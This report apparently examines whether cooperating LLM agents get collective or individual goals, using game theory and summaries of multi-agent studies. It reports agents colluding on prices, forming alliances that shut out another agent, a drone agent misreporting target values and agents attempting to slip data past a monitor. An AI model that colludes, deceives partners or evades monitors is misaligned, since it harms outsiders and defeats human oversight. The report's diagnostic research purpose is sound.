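# Collective and individual goals in cooperating software agents, and how to choose between them

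## What agents pursue and how group harm arises

A software agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them, usually towards some goal. Chess programs and self-driving cars are examples. Many newer agents are LLM agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM agent as a large language model joined to ordinary software that supplies tools, memory and a means of acting. A multi-agent system is a group of software agents that work in one environment, where each agent's result depends partly on what the others do.

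An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. One principal may run many agents. In other systems, each agent has a different principal, as when two people's scheduling assistants look for a meeting time.

A payoff is a number that scores an outcome for one agent, such as parcels delivered, money earned or minutes saved. *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) defines a payoff function as one that takes the actions of all the agents and returns a number for one of them. An agent's payoff therefore depends on the other agents' choices as well as its own.

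The system's designer must decide which number each agent tries to raise. For example, four delivery robots might share one charging station. Under a collective goal, every robot tries to raise the total number of parcels the fleet delivers. Designers who train agents on such a total call it a shared reward. Under individual goals, each robot tries to raise its own count, and a robot with a half-full battery may occupy the charger while an empty one waits. A designer can also use a weighted mixture, in which a robot's score includes its own parcels and, to some degree, everyone else's. The social weight is the share of the score that depends on the others.

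A single principal can pick any of these designs, but when the agents have different owners, usually nobody can impose a collective goal. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that rewriting the agents' objectives will probably not help when private, self-interested companies develop them independently.

The choice between collective and individual goals goes back to a division in early research on distributed artificial intelligence. *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems* (Durfee and Rosenschein, 1994) describes its history. Researchers in the older branch, distributed problem solving, started with a problem and asked how several computers could solve it together. They programmed all the agents, so they assumed the agents would share tasks and report truthfully. In the Contract Net, an early protocol of this kind, one agent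 announces a task, the eligible agents reply with honest estimates of how well they would do it, and the best bid wins, with no payment involved. Researchers in the newer branch, multi-agent systems, allowed agents to have different owners and borrowed from economics the assumption that each agent maximises its own payoff. The name "multi-agent system" now covers both branches.

### Goals, control and communication

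The choice of goal is easy to confuse with the choices of who controls the agents and whether they exchange messages. Reid and colleagues describe three typical arrangements inside a single organisation in which one of these choices does not determine the others.

| Arrangement | Control | Goals | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator with delegates | One agent splits up the job and assigns the pieces | The orchestrator has the main task, each delegate a sub-task | Through the orchestrator |
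| Collaborative swarm | No central controller | One shared high-level goal | Frequent, in all directions |
| Distributed task force | Each agent runs its own domain | Separate, and not always in line with the whole system's | Less frequent |

Neither the swarm nor the task force has a central controller, but the swarm has one goal and the task force has many. The task force also shows that agents with the same owner can have different goals. If a company's finance agent and IT agent each pursue their own department's target while drawing on the same limited resources, they can work against each other even if nobody planned it.

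Some of the confusion comes from the theory. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, contrasts a centralised solution, where each agent must follow exact orders, with a decentralised one, where each agent optimises its own selfish interests. These solutions differ both in who controls the agents and in what the agents pursue. A robot fleet with no dispatcher, in which every robot pursues the fleet's total payoff, fits neither description. Halpern does mention this case elsewhere in the survey, as a game in which all the players are agents of one designer and receive the designer's payoff.

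### A game in which giving does not pay

Four agents each hold 1 unit. Each decides, without seeing the others' decisions, how much of it to put into a common pool. The system doubles the pool and splits it equally among all four, whether they contributed or not. A unit in the pool thus becomes 2 units for the group, of which the giver gets back 0.5. In symbols:

payoff = 1 − own contribution + 0.5 × total contributions

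The table shows one agent's position when each of the others gives either everything or nothing.

| Others that give | Payoff if it keeps | Payoff if it gives | Group total if it keeps | Group total if it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 7 | 8 |

Keeping beats giving by 0.5 in every row. An individually rational agent chooses what is best by its own measure of success, given what it expects the others to do. Here it keeps its unit whatever it expects. All four agents keep, so each ends with 1 and the group has 4. Had all four given, each would have 2 and the group 8. The group loses half of what it could have had, although no agent malfunctioned and nobody told any agent to hurt the group. A bad result that arises from interaction, and that no single agent had orders to produce, is called a harmful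 emergent effect.

Economists call this a public goods game. It is a standard example of a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) gives the general condition. The multiplier must exceed 1, so that giving helps the group, but the multiplier divided by the number of agents must be below 1, so that giving hurts the giver. Here those numbers are 2 and 0.5. With a multiplier above 4, the dilemma would disappear because a giver would get back more than it put in. Adding agents without raising the multiplier reduces the giver's return, so with ten agents and the same doubling, a giver recovers only 0.2 of each unit it gives. The game in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) has four players and returns 0.4 to every member for each credit given. *Steering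 Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses ten agents and a multiplier of 5, which gives a return of 0.5.

Everyone keeping is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. An agent that switched to giving would lower its payoff from 1 to 0.5. Everyone giving is not an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to keeping would raise its payoff from 2 to 2.5.

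Computer scientists measure how much a group loses to self-interest with the price of anarchy, which Halpern traces to a 1999 paper by Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou. It is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest cost the group could achieve. When agents collect payoffs instead of bearing costs, it is the best possible total payoff divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. In the pool game it is 8 divided by 4, or 2. A value of 1 would mean that the group loses nothing when its members pursue their own interests. The loss can be small for drivers who each choose their own route. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the price of anarchy is then at most 4/3 if travel time rises linearly with congestion, though it has no upper limit if travel time can rise in other ways. A designer might well accept up to a third more travel time to avoid central control, which Halpern notes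 is hard to enforce and more vulnerable to failure.

Suppose all four agents have the collective goal instead, and the pool's rules stay the same. Each agent now scores an outcome by the group total, and each unit given raises that total by 1. Every agent therefore gives, again whatever the others do, and the group total reaches 8.

"Individually rational" has a second meaning in mechanism design, the study of how to write rules under which self-interested participants produce the result the designer wants. There, an arrangement is individually rational if an agent is no worse off for taking part. Suppose every member of the pool must give its unit, while an agent that stays out keeps its unit and gets no share. Joining yields 2 and staying out yields 1, so the arrangement is individually rational in this second sense. If giving were voluntary, it would still be irrational in the first sense.

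Language models often don't follow the self-interested prediction. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had six copies of one model play a related game with a shared pool. Each player started with 40 units and gave 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool missed a target of 120, a catastrophe destroyed everybody's savings with a probability that the experimenters set. When that probability was zero, contributing lost the player money and helped nobody else, but four of the five commercial models still contributed. Generosity cannot explain this, and Huynh and colleagues treat it as a default that does not respond to the stakes. Telling the models that only their own cash mattered reduced these contributions for most of them. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), seven of eleven models gave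 more at the end of a public goods game than at the start and only one gave less, whereas human contributions typically decline.

Relying on such habits would be rash. Within any one group in the Huynh experiment, the player that contributes less earns more, unless missing the target is certain to leave everyone with nothing. The same holds in the pool game, where a keeper always finishes 1 unit ahead of a giver. An operator who keeps only the best-earning agents may therefore be selecting against cooperation. When Huynh and colleagues simulated such selection within a single group of six, it favoured the model that contributed least, and the group met its target less often. In larger, randomly mixed populations, the result reversed at moderate and high risk, and an agent that contributed exactly its fair share did best.

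### A game in which nobody disagrees

A collective goal removes the conflict from the pool game. It helps much less in the following game, where two agents each choose A or B without consulting each other.

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent chooses A** | 10 each | 0 each |
| **Agent chooses B** | 0 each | 6 each |

In a common-interest game, all agents receive the same payoff in every outcome. Hammond and colleagues stress that the agents' preferences must be identical, not merely symmetric. For example, two agents that each want a single prize for itself have symmetric preferences, but they are rivals.

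Both agents choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B, because an agent that moved to A alone would drop from 6 to 0. Two agents that would both prefer A can therefore stay at B indefinitely. Replacing their individual goals with a collective goal does not change this, because the group totals of 20, 12 and 0 rank the outcomes in the same order as each agent's own payoffs.

What an agent should do depends on what it expects. If it believes that its partner will choose A with probability p, then A is worth 10p on average and B is worth 6(1 − p), so A is the better choice once p exceeds 0.375. That is a low bar, but other payoffs can raise it a great deal. In a two-agent game from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), the good equilibrium pays 0.55 each and the poor one 0.35 each, but an agent that tries for the good one alone ends up with −0.10. Trying is worthwhile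 only if the agent is more than 90% sure of its partner. (Its payoffs differ when the choices do not match, so the interests in that game are close without being identical.)

At p = 0.375, an agent is indifferent between A and B. If both agents choose at random with that probability, neither gains by changing, so this is a third equilibrium, worth only 3.75 to each agent. The price of anarchy is then 10/3.75, about 2.7, or 10/6, about 1.7, if random choices are excluded. Both values are well above 1, even though the agents have no conflict of interest. A designer can therefore infer from a high price of anarchy that a bad equilibrium exists, but not whether the agents' goals are to blame.

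Coordination is harder when two conventions are equally good. Driving on either the left or the right works, provided everybody does the same. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on a rule of pulling over to the left, based on Indian driving conventions. When paired, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

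Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found the same problem in a game designed to expose it. One player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog. She can signal to her partner Bob with a light bulb for free, or pay 5 to remove a wall so that he sees the animal himself. A correct guess by Bob earns the pair 10, and a wrong one loses them 10. The light would work perfectly if both players knew whether "on" meant cat or dog, but they have had no chance to agree on this. Removing the wall guarantees a net 5. Pairs of different frontier models averaged well below that. In one episode Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, chose "on means cat" while noting that it had no inherent reason to prefer it, and GPT-5.2, as Bob, settled on "on means dog" as the natural reading. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy, so greater capability does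 not reliably solve the problem.

Using copies of a single model helps in some games and hurts in others. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of thirteen models only that its counterparts ran the same model, and allowed no messages. Copies tended to do well in two-player games that reward matching choices. In games that reward different choices, several of the smaller models came close to the worst possible result, presumably because identical reasoning leads to identical moves. Results for teams of two or three were weaker still, though the study tested only the smaller, openly available models in teams.

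In *Distributed Problem Solving and Planning*, Durfee writes that a group needs both coherence, meaning that the agents want to work together, and competence, meaning that they know how. A collective goal supplies only coherence. Communication can often supply competence. Hammond and colleagues observe that when agents have the same preferences, one can announce its move and the others can follow, since the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. In the pool game, the same announcement achieves nothing among self-interested agents, because an agent that has promised to give still earns 0.5 more by keeping, and the others can work that out.

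### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by what the agents pursue and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when two agents get stuck at B. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and it covers any outcome that the agents could have replaced with one that is better for some of them and worse for none. The pool game ends in conflict in this sense, even though no agent is hostile. So do many simulations of shared fisheries and pastures. In GovSim, a test in which language models draw on a common resource, even the most advanced of 15 models prevented collapse only 54% of the time.

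Collusion is cooperation that harms people outside the group. The familiar case is sellers whose pricing programs keep prices high. Collusion upsets the ranking of the designs, as a small change to the pool game shows. Suppose that every unit in the pool also harms outsiders by 3. When all four agents give, the group gains 4 and the outsiders lose 12. A collective goal now produces the worst possible result, while selfish agents that keep their units do no harm. Colluding agents need not have started as rivals. Hammond and colleagues include agents whose interests already align, if they jointly pursue something people do not want.

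Plain error falls outside all three categories. Reid and colleagues imagine a supply chain in which a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K", and a purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units. Even if the two agents shared exactly the same goal, the company would still have materials it could not use.

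## Finding out whether conflicting goals cause the harm

The forecasting agent that misread "10.5K" as "105K" would have made the same mistake whatever its goal. A collective goal can fix only harm caused by conflicting goals. Before changing any agent's goal, a designer should find out whether the job needs several agents and whether any of them benefits from the harmful behaviour.

### Whether one agent would do

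*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without checking them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another. A hybrid team combines an orchestrator with some direct messages between agents. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 configurations. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total reasoning budget, so a team could not do better just by reasoning for longer.

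The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a centralised team 63.1%. In a Minecraft crafting task, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and every kind of team did worse. The independent team succeeded only 17.0% of the time. Averaged over all the tasks and team types, working in a team made almost no difference to the success rate.

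Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read the regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations. Crafting is harder to divide because a single agent can look up the recipe, move the materials and craft the object. In a centralised team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that everybody could already see, and a third did the crafting. Only the third agent was necessary, and the messages used up budget that the team needed for reasoning.

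The members of a team all worked on the same task and had no individual scores to protect. They already had a collective goal, so selfishness caused none of these losses.

Kim and colleagues offer a rough rule of thumb that adding agents tends not to help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The statistical effect behind this figure weakens when the analysis allows for results on the same set of tasks being related. Office tasks are a mild exception to the rule, as a decentralised team raised success from 62.9% to 66.4%. Adding agents may also fail to help when a single agent succeeds less than 45% of the time. On command-line tasks, a single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time, and a centralised team did 19% worse than that.

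The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Newer models can do more alone, so if the pattern still holds, fewer tasks now justify a team. But the study's budget averaged only 4,800 tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, and the pattern may not apply to jobs too big for any one agent.

Designers can easily run the comparison on their own tasks. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses one agent with all the tools as the baseline, then adds two agents and two feedback loops for each larger team. Designers can do the same and stop when a step brings no gain.

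### Whether the agents have reason to cooperate

Some jobs do need two agents, but the two may not want the same thing. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, studied agents whose goals overlap fully, partly or not at all. For an agent with one partner, their definition of a goal worth pursuing comes to this:

worthwhile goals = own goals ∩ (partner's goals ∪ goals achievable alone)

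The goal must benefit the agent, and the agent must be able to achieve it, either alone or because the partner wants it too.

One of the two test games takes place on a grid. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a corner it values, but only if both agents go there. It gets 0.2 for reaching the centre, even if it goes alone. An agent should go to a corner it values if its partner values the same one, and otherwise go to the centre.

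Agents can choose badly between collective and individual goals by pursuing goals that earn them no reward, waiting for help that will not come, or working alone when a willing partner is available. When the goals did not overlap, the agents that Taylor-Davies and colleagues trained sometimes went to a corner in vain, whatever the learning method. Agents trained with a general-purpose method chose the right tile less than 30% of the time. Those trained with the team's own method, which learns separately which goal to choose and how to reach it, did better overall. In the other game, where the agents gather fruit, they chose worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time but still cooperated too little when the goals overlapped.

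Information about the partner's goals mattered a great deal. In the fruit game, adding a component that learns to predict the partner's actions raised the average payoff by 5.5% when agents could see their partner's goals fairly clearly, and by 142.6% when they could not see them at all. These were pairs of small trained agents on fully visible grids, so the percentages will not carry over to language models. But where agents can tell each other their goals, that is easy to try before changing the goals themselves.

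Whether a collective goal is acceptable also depends on who owns the agents. Suppose the two agents in the grid game value different corners. If both go to the centre, each earns 0.2, for a total of 0.4. With a collective goal, both would go to a corner that one of them values, for a total of 1. A single owner would prefer that. But if each agent had its own owner, one owner would get 1 and the other would get nothing instead of 0.2. The second owner would have no reason to agree unless the agents took turns or the first owner paid the second.

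### Fifteen simulations of group harm

Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, argue that many risks come from agents acting together, or at cross-purposes, rather than from one agent acting alone. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, built fifteen simulations of such risks. Each has a task, fixed rules and a definition of harm chosen in advance. Between conditions, the researchers changed one feature of the interaction, such as a fee, a label or the wording of a goal. The last column below, added to their classification for this report, marks whether the agents had different goals.

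| Simulation | What counted as harm | Result | Conflicting goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sellers set prices | Prices rise, or stay at 15 or more | 4 of 15 runs | Yes |
| Three agents queue for cheap computing time | Some use all the cheap hours and another cannot finish | Tended to happen when favours were free, less often at $80 each | Yes |
| Three agents claim the steps of a project | A step has no taker after five rounds | 3 of 3 runs with two unrewarding steps | Yes |
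| One drone relays map data to another | Any false value | 8 of 8 runs | Partly |
| A supplier and a buyer haggle | The supplier takes most of the gains | Up to 68% when it knew the buyer's limit | Yes |
| A majority presses a decision-maker | Wrong final decision | 6 of 10 runs (news), 7 of 16 (phone repair) | No |
| A senior doctor recommends the wrong treatment | Wrong final plan | 10 of 10 runs with a label of authority, 0 of 10 without | No |
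| Three communities plan a festival | No agreement within ten rounds | 2 of 3 runs without a mediator, 0 of 3 with one | Yes |
| Trading agents have an outdated instruction | They change course late or never | 11 of 12 runs | No |
| Travel and trading agents get an ambiguous request | No agent asks what the user means | Every run | No |
| Three agents share the writing of a report | Duplicated work | Some in all 18 runs | No |
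| A picker and a packer run a warehouse | One does the other's job | 9 of 10 runs with one model, 0 of 10 with another | Yes |
| Five agents share a server | Requests exceed capacity | Under all three prompts | Yes |
| Two agents try to slip a number past a monitor | The number gets through | 0 of 10 runs | Yes, with the monitor |
| Three agents turn a product report into an advert | Distorted facts, graded from 1 to 10 | Group averages of 5.7 to 7.3 | Partly |

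In most of the simulations, a simple rule determined whether harm had occurred, but GPT-5 graded the adverts and the duplicated work. In the festival simulation, the agent that summarised the talks also scored how close they were to agreement. In the mediated runs, that agent was also the mediator, so it scored talks it had mediated itself.

Huang and colleagues offer thin evidence for their claim that these failures arise frequently and are not pathological cases. Most conditions had between three and ten runs, in situations built to provoke the failure, and several conditions used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old models. The simulations are better evidence of how these failures can happen than of how often they will.

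### Failures that come from incentives

The three sellers offered identical goods that cost 10 to make, and the cheapest seller won each round. Competition should have pushed the price down towards 10, but the sellers could send each other messages. Prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with a plain prompt, in none of five when the prompt advised valuing long-term returns, and in three of five when it added a patient personality. With so few runs, differences of this size could be due to chance. In one run, the sellers agreed on a price of 15 in the first round and kept to it. One seller in that run wrote of avoiding "any unnecessary competition".

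Self-interest led to this collusion, but a collective goal for the sellers would make it worse unless the measure also counted what customers pay.

In a stranger case, three agents queued for computing time on one graphics processor. Each had a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours were cheap, and no agent could afford either stage at the higher price after that. An agent that had just finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue. When this favour was free, agents A and C tended to help each other and shut out B. One agent wrote that returning the favour would "solidify a powerful alliance".

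Huang and colleagues count this as a monopoly, which it is for B's owner. But the two jobs took exactly 20 hours, the most the cheap period could hold. If all three had kept to the original queue, they would have finished their first stages after 18 hours and none could have paid for its second. The alliance that is counted as harm in the simulation is therefore the better choice when the collective goal is measured in finished jobs. If the designer is really concerned with fairness to B, the measure of the group's result has to include that fairness.

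In the drone simulation, one drone could see the whole map and told the other what each target was worth. Both had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own score second. The first drone still gave false values in every run, and 72 of its 128 reports were wrong. In one round, it reported the best target, worth 2, as worth 0, and the next best, worth 1, as worth 2. Its partner chose before it did and took the target worth 1, leaving the better one behind.

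The team scored 3 that round, the same as it would have with honest reports. Putting the team first did not rule out the lie, because the team's score did not depend on which drone got which target. Removing the individual score would remove the motive to lie. Huang and colleagues did not run the experiment without that score, so we can't rule out that some of the false reports were ordinary mistakes.

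The project simulation is a clearer case for a collective goal. Three agents had to claim three steps, two of which paid a fifth as much as the third for the same amount of time. The agents knew that the project would fail if any step went unclaimed. All three runs still failed, because agents put off claiming the low-paying steps, hoping another agent would take them. If each agent had cared only about finishing the project, the difference in pay would not have mattered.

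### Failures without selfishness

In the medical simulation, five agents handled a case in turn. The second gave the correct treatment plan, and the third, playing a biased senior doctor, recommended a wrong one. The last two agents chose the correct plan in all ten runs. When their prompts added that the third agent was highly experienced, they chose the wrong plan in all ten, although the prompts also warned that authorities can be wrong. Nothing in the set-up rewarded them for agreeing with the doctor, but they gave too much weight to the description of the third agent as highly experienced.

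In the phone-repair simulation, a similar error occurred more often when the mistaken agents were in the majority. Data analysts, relying on customer reviews, favoured slowing the phone's processor, while software engineers had found the bug that was responsible. The moderator chose the wrong remedy in six of eight runs with seven analysts and three engineers, but in only one of eight with three analysts and seven engineers.

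Huang and colleagues also blame majority pressure for the wrong verdicts in their news simulation, where agents judged a false story about a new battery. Their records fit that explanation poorly, because in four of the six wrong verdicts, most of the agents' true-or-false judgments had been correct and the summarising agent went against them. The story's famous outlets and high readership may have swayed the summarising agent instead.

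Unclear roles caused trouble too. When a user asked for a trip to Springfield, a name that many American cities share, GPT-4o on its own asked which one, but as the planner in a chain of agents it picked a city and passed the plan on. In the report-writing simulation, an allocator divided the work among three writers. The writers duplicated more work when they could also read the user's original request, so extra information can make this kind of problem worse.

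An example from Huang and colleagues' advert simulation suggests that the advertising agent's task led to the misleading claim. The first agent's summary kept the warning that a phone's digital zoom can reduce image quality. The advertising agent had that summary but still advertised a 10x zoom "without fear of losing quality". Its instructions were to write appealing copy, and they didn't mention keeping the facts intact. Huang and colleagues suggest that missing data was the cause, because the later agents never received the original product report. Giving the final agent that report would help only if checking the facts were part of its job.

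Agents can also misunderstand what another agent is asking for. Dignum and Dignum imagine someone who wants to avoid a visitor and has an assistant ask the host's assistant when the visitor will arrive. The host's assistant does not know, so it helpfully asks the visitor and explains who wants to know. Older agent languages had separate message types for "tell me if you know" and "find out for me". Ordinary language blurs the two, so agents can misunderstand each other even when their goals match.

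### The shared server and the limits of prompts

The server simulation tests directly whether a differently worded goal can remove a conflict. Five agents produced images, text, video, code and voice on one server, which could supply 20 units of computing power per round. Each agent asked for between 2 and 8 units, and its work improved with the amount it received. If the requests came to 20 or less, every agent got what it had asked for. Above 20, the server cut all the allocations:

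allocation = own request × (20 ÷ total requests)²

Because of the square, excessive requests waste capacity. The agents together receive 400 divided by the total they asked for, so requests of 40 units yield only 10. The formula gives these results for one agent:

| Each of the other four asks for | It gets, asking for 4 | It gets, asking for 8 | Group gets, if it asks for 4 | Group gets, if it asks for 8 |
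|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 11.1 | 10.0 |

Asking for 8 is the agent's best choice whatever the others do. If all five ask for 8, each gets 2 units when it could have had 4. This is a social dilemma like the pool game, and its price of anarchy, measured in computing power, is also 2.

Huang and colleagues tried three prompts, for five rounds each:

- **Self-first:** the agent's main goal was the quality of its own work, and its second goal was to keep total requests within capacity.
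- **System-first:** the same two goals in the opposite order.
- **No stated priority:** both goals, with no ranking.

Agents wasted the most capacity under the self-first prompt. The other two prompts improved efficiency, but the group still asked for too much under all three. After each round, the agents could see what they had received and how far the server had cut their allocations. Some still refused to ask for less and relied on the others to give way. Under every prompt, an agent still did better by requesting 8 units than by requesting 4. Huang and colleagues conclude that prompts can reduce the problem but not remove it, and that such systems may need stronger coordination or hard limits.

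That conclusion is reasonable for this server, but the experiment did not test a collective goal, because no prompt told the agents to maximise the combined quality of all five agents' work. The system-first prompt told them to respect a limit that depended on everyone's requests, so even an agent that wanted to obey had to guess how much the others would request. Some of the remaining waste may therefore have been miscoordination. Telling every agent that its fair share is 4 would help to test this. If the waste stopped, the agents had lacked a plan, and if it continued, they were putting themselves first or ignoring the prompt. The results also do not show how agents trained on a shared reward would behave. A server that refused any request above 4 would solve the problem under all three prompts.

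In the warehouse simulation, it is unclear whether there was any harm at all. A picker robot fetched items and a faster packer robot shipped them. Each robot earned 10 points for every operation it completed and lost 0.1 points for every idle second. The packer often had nothing to pack, and in nine of ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash it started fetching items itself. It never did so with GPT-4o mini, even as its score fell.

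The paper's overview lists shared team rewards and idling penalties as causes of such behaviour. But each robot in the simulation maximised its own score, so the result is not evidence against shared rewards. The scoring also counted every change of role as a failure, whether or not it slowed orders down. A robot may have helped by fetching an item while the picker was busy elsewhere, though it probably didn't help by racing the picker to an item the picker was already on its way to collect. The number of orders shipped would have shown whether the role changes did any harm.

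### Diagnosing a system

A designer can start by working out on paper whether the harmful action raises the agent's own score when the other agents' choices stay fixed. On the shared server, it does. In the medical simulation, the agents had no scores of their own, so changing their goals would not have addressed the harm.

The next step is to run the same task twice, changing only whether the agents are told to maximise their own results or the group's. If the harm shrinks under the group goal, incentives are at least part of the cause. If nothing changes, the agents may be ignoring the prompt. It helps to include one decision, such as the pool game, in which the two goals clearly require different choices.

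Another check is to let a single agent make all the decisions with all the data. If the harm remains, neither conflicting goals nor missing messages can explain it. The table applies these checks to the most common symptoms.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What should help | Cheap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team does worse than one agent | The task does not split well | Neither; use one agent | Give one agent the team's whole budget |
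| Agents overuse a shared resource | Each gains by taking more | Collective goal, or a hard limit if owners differ | Calculate one agent's gain from taking more while the others hold steady |
| Dull but necessary work goes undone | Rewards differ between tasks | Collective goal | Pay the same for every task |
| An agent misreports what it knows | It gains from what others believe | Collective goal; direct access to the data also helps | Remove its individual score and count the false reports |
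| Agents clash although they want the same result | No shared plan or convention | More data | Let one agent announce its choice first |
| Agents wait for help that never comes | Their goals do not overlap, or neither knows the other's | Data about goals; a collective goal if they have one owner | Tell each agent what the other wants |
| The group gains while outsiders lose | Collusion | Neither, unless the collective goal counts outsiders | Block messages between the agents and compare the results |
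| Talks stall over incompatible demands | No agent proposes a compromise | Neither; add a mediator | Ask the summarising agent to suggest one |
| The group overrules the agent with the best evidence | Too much weight on rank or numbers | Neither; change how the group decides | Hide titles and head counts, and keep the evidence the same |
| Agents repeat each other's work | Overlapping roles or too many agents | Neither; more data can make it worse | Remove one agent |
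| Agents guess what an unclear request means | No agent has the job of asking | Neither; assign that job | Give the same request to the model alone |
| Facts change as agents pass them on | Later agents cannot see the source, or their task favours exaggeration | More data, together with a duty to check | Give the last agent the source and ask it to list the differences |

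## Training all agents on one shared reward

On the shared server, a prompt could tell an agent to hold back, but requesting 8 units still gave the agent the best result. Training can change which action gives the best result. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a number, called a reward, based on how well they turn out. A learning program then adjusts the agent to make highly rewarded actions more likely.

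In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn in one environment. The most direct way to give them a collective goal is to add up their rewards and train every agent on the total:

shared reward = agent 1's reward + agent 2's reward + … + agent n's reward

In the pool game, an agent trained on its own payoff learns to keep its unit, while one trained on the group's total payoff learns to give it.

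### Who earned the reward

The shared reward measures how well the team did, but it doesn't show which agents were responsible. Working out how much each agent contributed is called credit assignment.

Suppose agents A, B and C fix bugs in a program, and the shared reward is the number of bugs they fix. C either fixes one bug or does nothing. The team attempts the same job four times, and the average reward is 6. A common training method gives each attempt an advantage, which in its simplest form is the attempt's reward minus that average.

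| Attempt | Fixed by A | Fixed by B | Fixed by C | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 (idle) | 9 | +3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 (idle) | 7 | +1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −3 |

The learning program makes every action in attempts 1 and 3 more likely and every action in attempts 2 and 4 less likely. C was idle in attempts 1 and 3, so it learns to be idle, even though it added a bug fix each time it worked. A and B happened to fix fewer bugs in the attempts where C worked.

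Splitting the total equally does not solve this, because C would still get 3 for doing nothing in attempt 1. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, concludes that an equal split seldom makes sense.

More attempts do help. If C's choice has no effect on A and B, their good and bad luck evens out over many attempts, and the total is on average 1 higher when C works. The shared reward therefore pushes C in the right direction, but through a lot of noise, and the noise grows with the team. Suppose each teammate's count varies independently with a standard deviation of 2. If the trainer compares m attempts in which C works with m in which it is idle, the difference between the two averages has a variance of 8 × teammates ÷ m. For C's contribution of 1 to be twice the standard error, the trainer needs:

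m = 32 × number of teammates

That is 64 attempts of each kind in a team of three, 256 in a team of nine and 3,200 in a team of 101. If C's reward counted only its own bug fixes, one attempt of each kind would be enough.

Long tasks make the problem worse, because an agent takes many actions before the result is known. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) calls the difficulty of finding which actions were responsible for the result temporal credit assignment. An agent that spends an hour on wrong turns and then finds the answer gets the same credit for the wrong turns as for the answer.

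An agent can learn to do little even after many attempts. Once one agent has learned something useful, a second agent's experiments can spoil the first one's results, so training discourages the second from experimenting. The 2018 survey calls this the lazy-agent problem. Unlike a free-rider in the pool game, a lazy agent earns no more than its teammates.

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) found lazy agents in pairs of language models trained together, one to plan and the other to carry out the reasoning. The study measured each agent's influence by how much its steps changed the reasoning that followed. After training, the reasoning agent had much less influence than its partner. Instructions against trivial replies helped, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than an untrained one, and the pair's score rose by only 0.6 points.

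One way to remove much of the noise is to give each agent a difference reward, which is the group's result minus what the result would have been without that agent's action. In attempt 1, C would get a reward of zero. But estimating the result without the action is hard in a long task, so it is useful to know how well agents can learn from a plain shared reward.

### A company of language models

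Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) tested this on a large scale at the company General Reasoning in *Avalon-M1*. They trained Avalon-M1-Mini, a 120-billion-parameter language model, to run small organisations. One copy of the model plays a chief executive, who reads the task, decides which specialists to hire and writes their role descriptions. Up to eight more copies play the specialists. They share files and a message board, and each can read everything the others have read or written.

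All the agents use the same model weights, so they differ only in their instructions and the information they have received. Training the model in one role can therefore affect its behaviour in every role.

The return is the total reward an organisation collects in one attempt at a task. For attempt i, Zarov and colleagues define it as:

R(i) = Σₖ Σₜ r(i, k, t)

Here r(i, k, t) is the reward for token t in agent k's work. The formula adds up these rewards over all tokens and all agents, with late rewards counting as much as early ones.

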